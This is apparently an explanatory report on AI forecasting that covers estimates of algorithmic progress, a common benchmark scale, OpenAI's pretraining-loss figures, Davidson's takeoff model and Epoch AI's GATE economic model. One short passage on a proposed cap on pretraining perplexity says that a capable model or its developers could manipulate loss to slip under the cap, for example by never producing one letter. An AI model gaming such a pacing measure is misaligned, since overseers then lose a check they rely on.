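Small differences in halving time produce very large differences in the total gain over a decade. Ho and colleagues wrote that progress between 2014 and 2023 was worth about 22,000 times more compute, which implies a halving time of about 7.5 months over nine years. A halving time of 8.4 months would give a gain of about 7,400-fold over the same nine years, and the ends of the 95% interval would give about 190-fold and 17 million-fold.

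They estimated that physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, a little under 60% of that growth came from physical compute. Compute's share was larger under the Shapley method, at 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance depending on the models compared, with algorithms accounting for the other 5% to 40%. Algorithms accounted for 41% of the improvement from a 2012 network to one from 2016, but only about 7% of the improvement from an early transformer to GPT-3, when developers were scaling up quickly.

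The main weakness is that methods improved as compute grew. When nearly every newer model is also larger, it is hard to separate the two causes statistically. The researchers also could not separate better algorithms from better data, so the halving time covers both. And they had not seen a gain near 22,000-fold in their own dataset. To observe one, they would have needed an early model trained with an enormous amount of compute, or a modern model trained with very little compute that performed as well as a much larger old one.

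### One scale for many benchmarks

Loss on old Wikipedia text is a narrow measure of what a model can do, but most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable, and two recent models might both get nearly everything right on an old test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to place models on a single scale even when they have taken different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this method with different units.

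The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is

score = σ (slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the paper's capability estimates give the following scores.

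| Model | Estimated capability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 47% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 2.65 | 93% |

The researchers know only the scores, so they have to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes. They fitted all of these together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, adjusting them until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. If GPT-4 and a newer model have no benchmark in common, they can still be linked through a third model that shares one with each of them. To strengthen these links, the researchers dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

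The scores alone do not determine the units, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On the public index, which uses larger numbers, Stewart reports a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, five points above the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra.

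The method uses no dates, compute figures or human ratings, yet its ranking of models broadly matches users' experience. The capability scores also predict METR's measurements of the length of tasks a model can complete, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

No single number can describe everything a model can do. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves locating images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The number also depends on the mix of tests. Splitting one benchmark into two halves would double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. The hardest tests may look harder than they are, because almost all the scores on them are near zero.

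Epoch AI can also use the index to look for accelerations. On simulated data, the researchers usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but they raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. On real data, they found that progress had sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. This 1.95-fold increase was just below the doubling they had set as their criterion.

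### How the sixfold gain is derived

To estimate algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln (training compute) + b

The constant k measures the benefit of extra compute, and b rises as methods improve. The researchers first estimated k from models that differed in compute but not in methods. They found three such families (Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models in each. The average k across the families was 0.168.

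With k fixed, they could calculate b for every model with a known amount of training compute. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. Over a year, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) = 5.9, or about six

The estimate of a sixfold annual gain depends on k, which comes from 12 models made by one company. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a fourfold annual gain, and LLaMA 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold one. Ho and colleagues did not know why LLaMA 3.1 differed so much and had no good reason to exclude it. Their overall range is a factor of 1 to 50 per year, so the central estimate is very imprecise.

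It is faster than the rate in the 2024 paper, which works out at about 2.8 times a year. The two studies measure somewhat different things. The 2024 paper covers only pretraining, whereas benchmark scores also reflect post-training, including the training that made reasoning models possible. Those models use more compute when answering, and the formula counts any resulting improvement as algorithmic progress.

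### Three rates over five years

Cotra mostly assumed that algorithmic progress would halve compute requirements every two to three years. The gap between the middle of that range and the later estimates grows quickly:

- Halving every 2.5 years reduces the requirement 2² = 4 times in five years.
- Halving every 8 months reduces it 2^7.5, or about 180, times.
- A sixfold gain each year reduces it 6⁵, or about 7,800, times.

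A forecast built on the first rate would overstate the compute needed five years later by a factor of 45 if the second rate is right, and by nearly 2,000 if the third is. The effect on dates is smaller, because spending and chip prices also affect when a model becomes affordable. The early assumptions in biological anchors are that spending doubles every two years and chip prices halve every two and a half. Under these assumptions, a training run that starts out a million times too expensive becomes affordable as follows.

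| Algorithmic progress | With no ceiling | With a ceiling of 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 2.5 years | 15 years | 15 years |
| Halving every 8 months | 8 years | 11 years |
| Sixfold each year | 6 years | 11 years |

The ceiling is Cotra's limit on total algorithmic progress for two of her anchors. With it, the two faster rates give the same date, because both reach the limit well before the training run becomes affordable. Anyone who updates the rate in her model also needs to ask whether the ceiling still makes sense. Progress at sixfold a year would reach 1,000-fold in less than four years.

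Cotra deliberately set her rate below the one seen on image recognition, to allow for the difference between a narrow benchmark and a transformative task. The higher rates are therefore not simply corrections to her figure. Language models and broad benchmarks are better evidence about a transformative task than AlexNet, but they still differ from it.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All of these calculations apply the same efficiency factor to training runs of every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by trying to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. Neil Thompson, an early adviser to Epoch AI, co-wrote both this paper and the one that produced the figure.

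They started with small transformers. They removed or replaced one modern component at a time, such as the way the network keeps track of word order, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped, so the combined improvements over an older type of network called an LSTM were equivalent to using 7.9 times as much compute, rather than the 21.7 times given by multiplying the separate gains. Even after adding published estimates for innovations they had not tested, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at this scale.

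They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew. The gains from ordinary improvements to transformers hardly did, but the advantage of transformers over LSTMs increased from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. Correcting how developers divide compute between model size and data also brought gains that grew with scale. Developers who followed a 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues had made their models too large and trained them on too little data. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study recommended increasing model size and data in equal proportion.

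Extending these trends to a 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gives the following gains over an LSTM.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and the researchers suggest that better data, small innovations they did not study, or errors in their own trends could explain the rest.

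The 352-fold figure comes from a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and at 20 tokens per parameter it would take only about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. The projection therefore covers about five orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope would change the result a lot. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. The finding that small-scale gains were modest is more secure because it doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

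When an algorithm's advantage varies with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a developer that uses the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year and only increases its compute. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises 63% a year, even though its algorithm never changes, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Relative to an ordinary transformer, the gain is a constant factor of two, so the rate of progress is zero.

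The choice of comparison model matters even without a long time series. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, roughly half of what GPT-3 took. Magic puts its advantage over the scaling trend for leading open models at more than tenfold. An analyst could get very different rates of algorithmic progress depending on which figure they used.

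*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a simple formula to show how strong scale-dependence would change a forecast. If A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, the usual model makes capability equal to A × T. An extreme alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose compute (T) is 100 and algorithm quality (A) is 50, so capability is 5,000. Doubling A to 100 doubles capability. Doubling A again has no effect, because there is not enough compute to use the better algorithms. If T then also rises to 200, capability quadruples. An analyst who credited compute with only a doubling would attribute the other doubling to new algorithms, even though those algorithms already existed.

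If most algorithmic gains depend on scale, a shortage of chips or power would slow algorithmic progress as well as growth in compute. A forecaster who treated the two as separate trends would predict a slowdown only in compute.

### Progress with a fixed supply of chips

The objection also bears on the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own algorithms faster and faster while the supply of chips barely grows. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, replied that scale-dependence makes this less likely, but probably not by much. In many models of such an explosion, the outcome depends on a ratio called r:

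r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, improvements lead to further improvements fast enough for progress to accelerate, while below 1, diminishing returns slow it down. Compute grew over the period covered by the data, so scale-dependent gains make efficiency appear to grow faster than it would with a fixed supply of compute, and the estimate of r is too high.

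Davidson's answer assumes that AI companies measure their progress by comparing each new model with their methods from a year or less before, when training runs were only a few times smaller. In his example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold.

To correct for scale, the company should train a model with its 2026 methods on only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold. This lowers the growth rate by about a quarter on a logarithmic scale, which also lowers r.

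The correction is much smaller than the difference between an LSTM at small scale and a transformer at 2023 scale, since compute has had little time to grow. But Davidson made up the numbers to illustrate the method. A reduction of a quarter would also be decisive in some cases, because it would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9, which is below the threshold. An r of 3 would stay well above it. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the results of the smaller training runs, which would replace his guess with a measurement.

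His argument applies less well to Epoch AI's estimates, which compare methods over several years of rapid growth in compute. It also doesn't settle whether researchers could keep finding methods that work without more compute after the first few months of a real explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers one reason they might. Developers may have found so many methods that favor large scale because they expected to have more compute, and with a fixed supply they might look for different ones.

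### OpenAI's loss record

Until late 2026, outsiders had to study these questions with public models and estimated compute. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of the company's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that developers should use pretraining loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards, and acknowledged that releasing the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

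The figures are log-perplexities. A model's log-perplexity on a text is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would score 0. OpenAI tested its base models, before post-training, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training data.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

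In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months. Cotra, who now works at METR, and Denain, who had worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, fitted the lines with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham.

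In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) took the chart as evidence that pretraining was still yielding gains. The chart supports that conclusion, but the factor of seven is less certain because OpenAI's record covers only 13 models, and a few of them can determine the second slope. Progress before 2026 was also uneven. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, as much as the first line falls in three and a half years.

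Scaling laws make the acceleration more surprising. Loss has a floor because no model can predict text perfectly, and each equal reduction takes a larger multiple of compute as a model approaches that floor. Steady growth in effective compute should therefore flatten the curve over time. OpenAI must have increased its effective compute faster than before, through better methods, better data, larger training runs or some combination.

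Turning the curve into a rate of algorithmic progress would require each model's training compute and the floor, which Pachocki listed among the unknowns. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.154, the exponent from the Chinchilla study. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would then take about 19 times as much effective compute if the floor is 0.5, and about 270 times as much if it is 0.65.

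Testing on code might also exaggerate the acceleration, because developers now train their models on more of it. Ivanov examined this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 whose base models anyone can download and test. He found that their log-perplexities on code, web text and other material were closely related. This mildly supports OpenAI's choice to test on code, although its own models may differ.

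Ivanov's main result is that pretraining loss does not capture about half of the improvement in the best open models. Among models with the same log-perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. That half came from changes outside pretraining, mostly in post-training. The share could well be different at OpenAI or Anthropic, which may spend much more on post-training.

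Loss also becomes less reliable if developers have a reason to manipulate it. Pachocki proposed common limits on pre-training perplexity that developers would agree not to cross until they could monitor their models better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, supported such limits but noted that a very capable model could have infinite perplexity if it never used the letter Z. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also warned that developers could keep improving their algorithms under a limit, then catch up quickly once it was lifted.

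### Anthropic's claim about algorithms

In his December 2026 post about Anthropic's training compute, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, though compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

The 2024 study of language models had attributed most of the progress to compute. Both findings can be right, because that study covered only pretraining and only up to 2023. The Rosetta Stone figures already suggest a more even split. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it raises capability by 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units, each year. That is about half of the 0.55 units that the best models gained annually, so algorithms would account for the other half.

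The split is sensitive to errors in the compute estimates. If training compute had only doubled each year, it would explain 0.12 units. Algorithms would then explain the other 0.43, which would take an efficiency gain of about 13 times a year instead of six. The split shifts this way only if analysts' overestimates of compute have grown over time.

Kaplan said that outsiders have typically overestimated Claude's training compute. This is consistent with faster algorithmic progress, but he did not say whether the error had grown. Anthropic could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing compute figures alongside its loss curve. It would still be difficult to separate the contributions of algorithms and compute, because researchers use compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

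## Combining compute, algorithms and the economy in one model

Cotra set the future paths of spending, chip prices and algorithms in advance, independently of one another. In practice they could reinforce each other. AI that does part of the world's work brings in money, which pays for more chips and research, and AI may do some of that research. Tom Davidson modeled this feedback for Open Philanthropy, and Epoch AI later built a more detailed economic model, GATE. Epoch AI also tried to replace Cotra's brain comparison with a calculation based on scaling laws.

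### Davidson's takeoff model

In 2023 Davidson asked whether human-level AI would arrive suddenly or only after years of AI that was nearly as capable. His summary, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, describes a framework in which AI improves continuously as developers add training compute and find better algorithms. He measured takeoff as the time between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted this period would last about three years and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

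The framework needs an estimate of the effective compute required to train AI that can do everything. Davidson's median was 10³⁶ FLOP. It also needs the "FLOP gap", which is how many times larger that requirement is than the one for AI that is only starting to affect the economy. If effective compute grows at a steady rate,

length of takeoff in years = log (FLOP gap) ÷ log (yearly growth factor)

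Suppose the gap in effective compute is 10,000-fold. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms make each unit of compute 2.8 times as effective each year, effective compute grows 14-fold a year and takeoff lasts 3.5 years. In the full model, the growth factor changes during takeoff as AI contributes to research.

Davidson designed the model, and Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations for his report. Epoch AI also built a public website, described in its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, where visitors can run the model with their own values.

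Davidson still had to choose how fast investment would grow. He agreed with a critic that his assumptions about economic growth were aggressive and unrealistic, but he thought the share of output invested in AI mattered more. That share depends on whether investors will spend on the promise of automation or wait for results. In GATE, Epoch AI tried to calculate the share instead of assuming it.

### The Direct Approach

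Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a way to estimate the training requirement without reference to biology. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the floor that loss cannot fall below. A model that reached E would give every possible next word the same probability it has in human writing, so nobody could tell its output from a person's. Reaching E would take infinite compute, so Barnett's post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* places human-level performance slightly above it. The task is then to work out how far above. He used scientific research as his example.

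Imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and updates the odds that a human wrote it. For human text, each token moves the natural logarithm of the odds by an average amount equal to the model's excess loss, which is its loss minus E. A perfect judge who starts at even odds and wants to reach 99 to 1 therefore needs about

tokens needed = ln 99 ÷ excess loss = 4.6 ÷ excess loss

With an excess loss of 0.1, the judge needs 46 tokens to tell the model from a human. For the model to pass as human over 4,600 tokens, roughly the length of a short scientific paper, its excess loss would have to fall to 0.001. Under the Chinchilla law, excess loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.154, so a hundredfold reduction takes about 10¹³ times as much compute.

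Human judges are less sensitive than this, and Barnett and Besiroglu set their standard by what a trained expert could detect. If the expert needs ten times as much text as a perfect judge, an excess loss of 0.01 is low enough, and the model needs only three million times as much compute. The compute estimate therefore depends heavily on the judge's skill, and it also depends on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.18 instead of 0.154, the same tenfold reduction in excess loss would take 360,000 times as much compute. *Now this is forecasting*, an outside explanation of the method, mentions that Epoch AI later tried to replicate the Chinchilla law because it was such an important input.

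Barnett and Besiroglu presented the result as a possible upper bound, since a model might do a job well without imitating people so closely. The bound is valid only if a model that can write like a scientist over a long stretch can also do the science, and if the scaling law holds far beyond the models used to fit it.

In May 2023 Epoch AI released the *Direct Approach interactive model*, which combined the compute requirement with projections of algorithmic progress, investment and the price of compute. The 50% chance of transformative AI by 2033 that Henshall reported came from this model. Epoch AI warns readers not to take the model's output as the authors' overall view of when transformative AI will arrive.

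*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* tested the model with figures from the XPT forecasting tournament. Inputs from that tournament had moved the biological anchors model's median to about 2090, but the Direct Approach still implied transformative AI by 2070. The forecasters themselves put the probability by that year below 20%, so they presumably rejected the model's assumptions as well as its inputs.

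### GATE: from investment to effective compute

Epoch AI released GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in March 2025. It models the whole world economy in three modules. The first converts spending into effective compute, the second converts effective compute into automated work, and the third converts work into output. Part of the output then pays for more AI. *GATE* (2025), the paper that sets out the equations, explains AI engineering to economists and growth theory to AI researchers.

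In the first module,

effective compute = chip capacity × software efficiency

Chip capacity is the number of FLOP the world's AI chips can perform in a year. It grows as companies buy chips and shrinks by 30% a year as old ones wear out or become obsolete. Hardware efficiency (performance per dollar) and software efficiency both improve through research. For each of them,

yearly growth = θ × X^(−φ) × R^λ × (room left)

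X is the current level of efficiency, R is research spending, and θ is a constant that makes the formula match recent growth. The default λ is 0.14, so doubling research spending raises the growth rate by only 10%. A positive φ means that progress gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. The last factor falls from 1 to 0 as efficiency approaches a ceiling. With the default ceiling of 10,000-fold for software, this factor has halved once efficiency has risen a hundredfold.

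A software improvement makes every installed chip more useful, whereas a hardware improvement affects only new chips. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, knew of no earlier economic model that captured this difference, which he thought essential.

The supply chain for chips cannot expand quickly, so GATE charges more for faster growth. If x is the amount of capacity bought in a year as a fraction of existing capacity, the default settings multiply the normal price by

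((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8x

Expanding capacity by 50% a year costs 3.75 times the normal price, and expanding it by 100% a year costs ten times the normal price.

### From compute to automated work

GATE ranks all the world's work from the easiest task to automate to the hardest, but doesn't place specific jobs in that ranking. The share of work that AI can do depends on the effective compute used to train the largest model. AI can also do more of the work if models use more compute when answering. By default, every hundredfold increase in compute used for answering has the same effect as a tenfold increase in training compute, up to a maximum benefit of about 300-fold.

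If C is training compute including this benefit, the automated share starts to rise once C passes about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP:

share = 10% + 90% × (log₁₀ C − 30.6) ÷ (36.5 − 30.6)

Each tenfold increase in C automates another 15% of tasks, and all tasks are automated at 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. When the simulation starts in 2025, the largest training run is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which counts as 1.6 × 10²⁸ with the maximum benefit. The share therefore stays at 10% until effective training compute has grown 230-fold. If training compute grew fivefold a year and software efficiency 1.7-fold, that growth would take about two and a half years.

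Being able to automate a task is different from having enough computing power to do a lot of it. GATE counts "digital workers":

digital workers on a task = compute assigned to it ÷ compute needed to match one person

Running one digital worker takes between 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest task and 10²⁴ for the hardest. A supply of 10²⁸ FLOP a year could run ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task, but only 10,000 on the hardest. Tasks that are just within reach need more compute because the model has to run for longer on each one.

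### From automated work to output

The growth module uses a standard production function:

output = constant × labor^0.65 × capital^0.35

Labor combines the number of workers on each task, w, whether human or digital:

labor = (average of w^ρ across all tasks)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ describes how well tasks substitute for one another. At ρ = 1, a surplus of one task fully makes up for a shortage of another. When ρ is negative, tasks depend on each other, as when a factory has plenty of parts but too few people to assemble them. GATE allows only negative values, with a default of −0.65.

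Suppose every task begins with one unit of human labor, and automating a task raises its labor to 100 units. Capital stays fixed and people remain in their original jobs. Output is then as follows, as a multiple of its starting level.

| Share of tasks automated | Very poor substitutes (ρ = −5) | GATE default (ρ = −0.65) | Good substitutes (ρ = 0.5, not allowed in GATE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.05 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
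| 60% | 1.13 | 2.3 | 11 |
| 90% | 1.35 | 6.9 | 18 |
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Output rises fairly steadily as automation spreads if tasks are good substitutes, because the economy can produce more of whatever AI does well. If they are very poor substitutes, the last few human tasks limit output until AI can do them too. The default setting is between these two cases. With that setting, output at 60% automation would be 4.0 instead of 2.3 if people could move freely into the remaining jobs, as GATE normally assumes.

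These are levels of output, so the growth rate depends on how fast the economy reaches them. A 40% increase amounts to 18% a year over two years but 3.4% a year over ten.

GATE has no separate investors or companies. A single "social planner" decides each year how to divide output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and how to divide computing power between training models and running them. The planner tries to give people the greatest satisfaction from consumption over time. Satisfaction from consuming an amount c in a year is

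(c^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η)

where η is 1.45, so an extra dollar is worth less to richer people. The planner also discounts the future by 5% a year. A computer starts with a guess at all the decisions for 160 years and adjusts them repeatedly until it finds no further improvement.

### Which inputs are measured

GATE's inputs range from official statistics to guesses. These are some of the main defaults.

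| Input | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| World output | $110 trillion a year | World Bank data |
| Chip performance | 10¹⁸ FLOP a year per dollar | Speed and price of Nvidia's H100 |
| Growth in hardware efficiency | 27.5% a year | Past trend in chips |
| Chip depreciation | 30% a year | Failures in one supercomputer |
| Growth in software efficiency | 70% a year | Measured progress, reduced by judgment |
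| Substitution between tasks (ρ) | −0.65 | Published estimates for whole economies |
| Steepness of chip expansion costs | Exponent of 4 | Judgment |
| Ceiling on software efficiency | 10,000-fold | Judgment |
| Compute to match a person on the hardest task | 10²⁴ FLOP a year | Carlsmith's brain estimate, increased |
| FLOP gap | About 10⁶-fold | Judgment from weak evidence |
| Compute to automate everything | 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP | Cotra's biological anchors |

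In its documentation, Epoch AI names the compute needed for full automation, the FLOP gap and the returns to research as the inputs that matter most. The first two are among the least certain. The compute needed for full automation ranges from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. With the other defaults unchanged, training compute would have to grow only sixfold before automation sped up at the low end, but 24,000-fold at the high end.

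The most important number in Epoch AI's most ambitious model was a 2020 estimate by one Open Philanthropy analyst, Ajeya Cotra. Epoch AI had measured a doubling time of eight months for software progress in language models, but it used 16 months in the model, for the same reason that Cotra had slowed her own rate.

The paper and the documentation are also inconsistent in places. The documentation puts λ ÷ φ for software research at 1.25, while the paper's values of 0.14 and 0.32 give 0.44. The difference matters because this ratio corresponds to r in the debate about a software intelligence explosion, and the two values lie on opposite sides of the threshold of 1. The paper's section on solving the model still contains two notes from one contributor to another about what to add. A public model lets outsiders look for such problems, but professional staff and outside reviewers had not caught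 them all before publication.

### Headline results

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that with the model's default settings, economic growth can exceed 20% a year by the time AI can do 30% of tasks, a speed that surprised them. The world economy has recently grown at about 3% a year. Economists who study such scenarios call growth above 30% a year "explosive", and reaching it takes automation of roughly 50% to 70% of tasks.

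Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), describes a wider set of simulations, in which growth during the period of automation is 2 to 20 times its recent average. Even with modest returns to research, the simulated world builds enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

The planner invests heavily long before AI produces much. Potlogea and Ho put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward by even one year could be worth more than that investment.

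The planner accepts very poor value for money to expand capacity quickly. Starting from a capacity of 10²⁸ FLOP a year, raising chip spending from $200 billion to $25 trillion would buy only about four times as much new capacity, because of the penalty for fast expansion.

Epoch AI did not present these figures as forecasts. Potlogea and Ho called the default result of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and the announcement called the share of output going to AI unrealistic. They asked readers to take only qualitative lessons from GATE, chiefly that AI could speed up growth more easily than they had thought and that much larger investments could be justified.

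Even these lessons are hard to draw without relying on the numbers. Whether growth accelerates sharply depends on how fast the automated share rises, which in turn depends on the same uncertain inputs. The qualitative result is more convincing where it holds under large changes in the settings, and much of the debate has been about whether it does.

### Bottlenecks and tasks that stay human

Economists often doubt explosive growth because of the Baumol effect. When one activity becomes very productive, the price of its output falls, and activities that improve more slowly take up a growing share of the economy. The blog post *On Not Feeling the AGI* quotes an example from Ben Jones, who reviewed an earlier report by Davidson. In 2018 an Illinois farmer with a single combine harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. Agriculture was once about half of US output and is now a couple of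 percent, so further gains in farm productivity hardly affect total output.

GATE includes this effect. In the example above, at the default ρ and 60% automation, automated tasks account for only 7% of the value of labor, but output still more than doubles because AI has taken over so many tasks. Potlogea and Ho replied that even much more severe bottlenecks usually did not prevent a large acceleration, and concluded that economists overrate Baumol effects.

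This reply depends on GATE's assumption that AI will eventually be able to do everything. At ρ = −5 in the example, output has risen by only 35% when 90% of tasks are automated, and most of the gain comes from the last 10%. The documentation suggests that users who doubt full automation can cap the share of automated tasks, for example at 80%. If the cap is high enough, it says, the results up to that point are generally similar. Results after that point still differ. If people stay in their jobs and capital is fixed, automating 80% of tasks at the default ρ could raise output at most fivefold, however many digital workers there were.

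Golub objected that ρ stays constant throughout the simulation. An AI system that assists an experienced worker today might manage or replace that worker later, and new tasks may appear as old ones disappear. He thought many of the qualitative results might be fragile if ρ changed over time or varied across the economy. *GATE* concedes that a single fixed number is too simple. Potlogea and Ho tested different values of ρ, but each value was still constant, so the tests do not answer Golub's objection.

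### Slow adoption and missing robots

In GATE, AI can start doing a task as soon as a capable model exists and there is enough computing power to run it. In reality, companies also have to reorganize their work, customers have to accept the change, and physical jobs need robots. Potlogea and Ho acknowledged that GATE leaves out robotics and the slow spread of technology. Epoch AI also admitted that treating software as a perfect substitute for every human worker had produced some of the unrealistic results.

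Slow adoption is probably the most serious objection to the growth rates. It could turn two years of very fast growth into ten or twenty years of moderately faster growth without changing how much AI can eventually do. GATE's penalty for expanding chip production delays automation somewhat, but it does not capture the delay from offices that keep their old procedures after a suitable AI model is available.

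An optional setting models one kind of delay by keeping workers in their original tasks even after AI takes those tasks over. The default is the opposite extreme, with workers changing jobs instantly. The paper describes neither as realistic, and leaves retraining and job searches to future versions.

### Perfect foresight

Unlike investors, the planner knows from the start that AI will be able to do all work and how much compute this will take. Epoch AI therefore added an option in which the planner considers several possible limits to automation and rules each one out as AI passes it. Another option, the "R&D wedge", accounts for a company capturing only part of the benefit of its research, because others can copy it.

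Potlogea and Ho combined the two, setting the wedge to ten and assuming a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it could reach 100%. This lowered initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. When they also kept workers in their original jobs, growth was 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, similar to the fastest growth in East Asia in the 20th century. Growth still became explosive around full automation.

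They could not say why real investment was so much lower than in the model. They suggested that investors might expect regulation or taxes, fear that physical work will be costly to automate, or follow one another. They conceded that investors might see important flaws in the model, but still took the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

That conclusion is weak. Investment is one of the few GATE results that anyone could check against reality immediately, and the model missed it by a factor of more than a hundred, based on its own figure of $200 billion for 2024. An error that large is at least as good a reason to doubt the model as to doubt investors. Even in the uncertain scenario, the planner knows that there are only two possibilities and how likely each is, while real investors know neither.

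### Regulation and competition

*GATE* acknowledges that the model leaves out rules that could keep AI out of jobs such as judge or lawyer. Users can imitate some policies by changing the inputs, for example by taxing chips or capping training runs. But governments, voters and professional bodies in the model never respond to events.

The planner also has no competitors. The podcast episode *Techno prophets try macroeconomics* describes the growth module as fairly standard, with one representative agent making all the big saving and investment decisions. Golub accepted this as a reasonable starting point because competition would lead to the same result if markets were complete and research had no side effects. He wanted Epoch AI to add taxes and subsidies, and expected this to be easy.

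He also questioned the R&D wedge's assumption that private companies do too little AI research. Companies ignore some of the benefits of their research, but they also ignore some of the harms, including loss of control of weapons, biological hazards and political instability. Slowing research could therefore be good for society. Potlogea and Ho agreed that readers should weigh these harms against the argument for more investment, but GATE does not include the harms.

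Potlogea and Ho gave a general reason for not building every bottleneck into the default version. Modelers who keep adding obstacles until the results look normal may only be forcing the model to give the answer they want. This is a fair warning about adjusting a model after seeing its output, but it is less persuasive as a reason to omit laws and slow adoption, which economists knew about before anyone ran GATE.

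### Too cautious for some AI researchers

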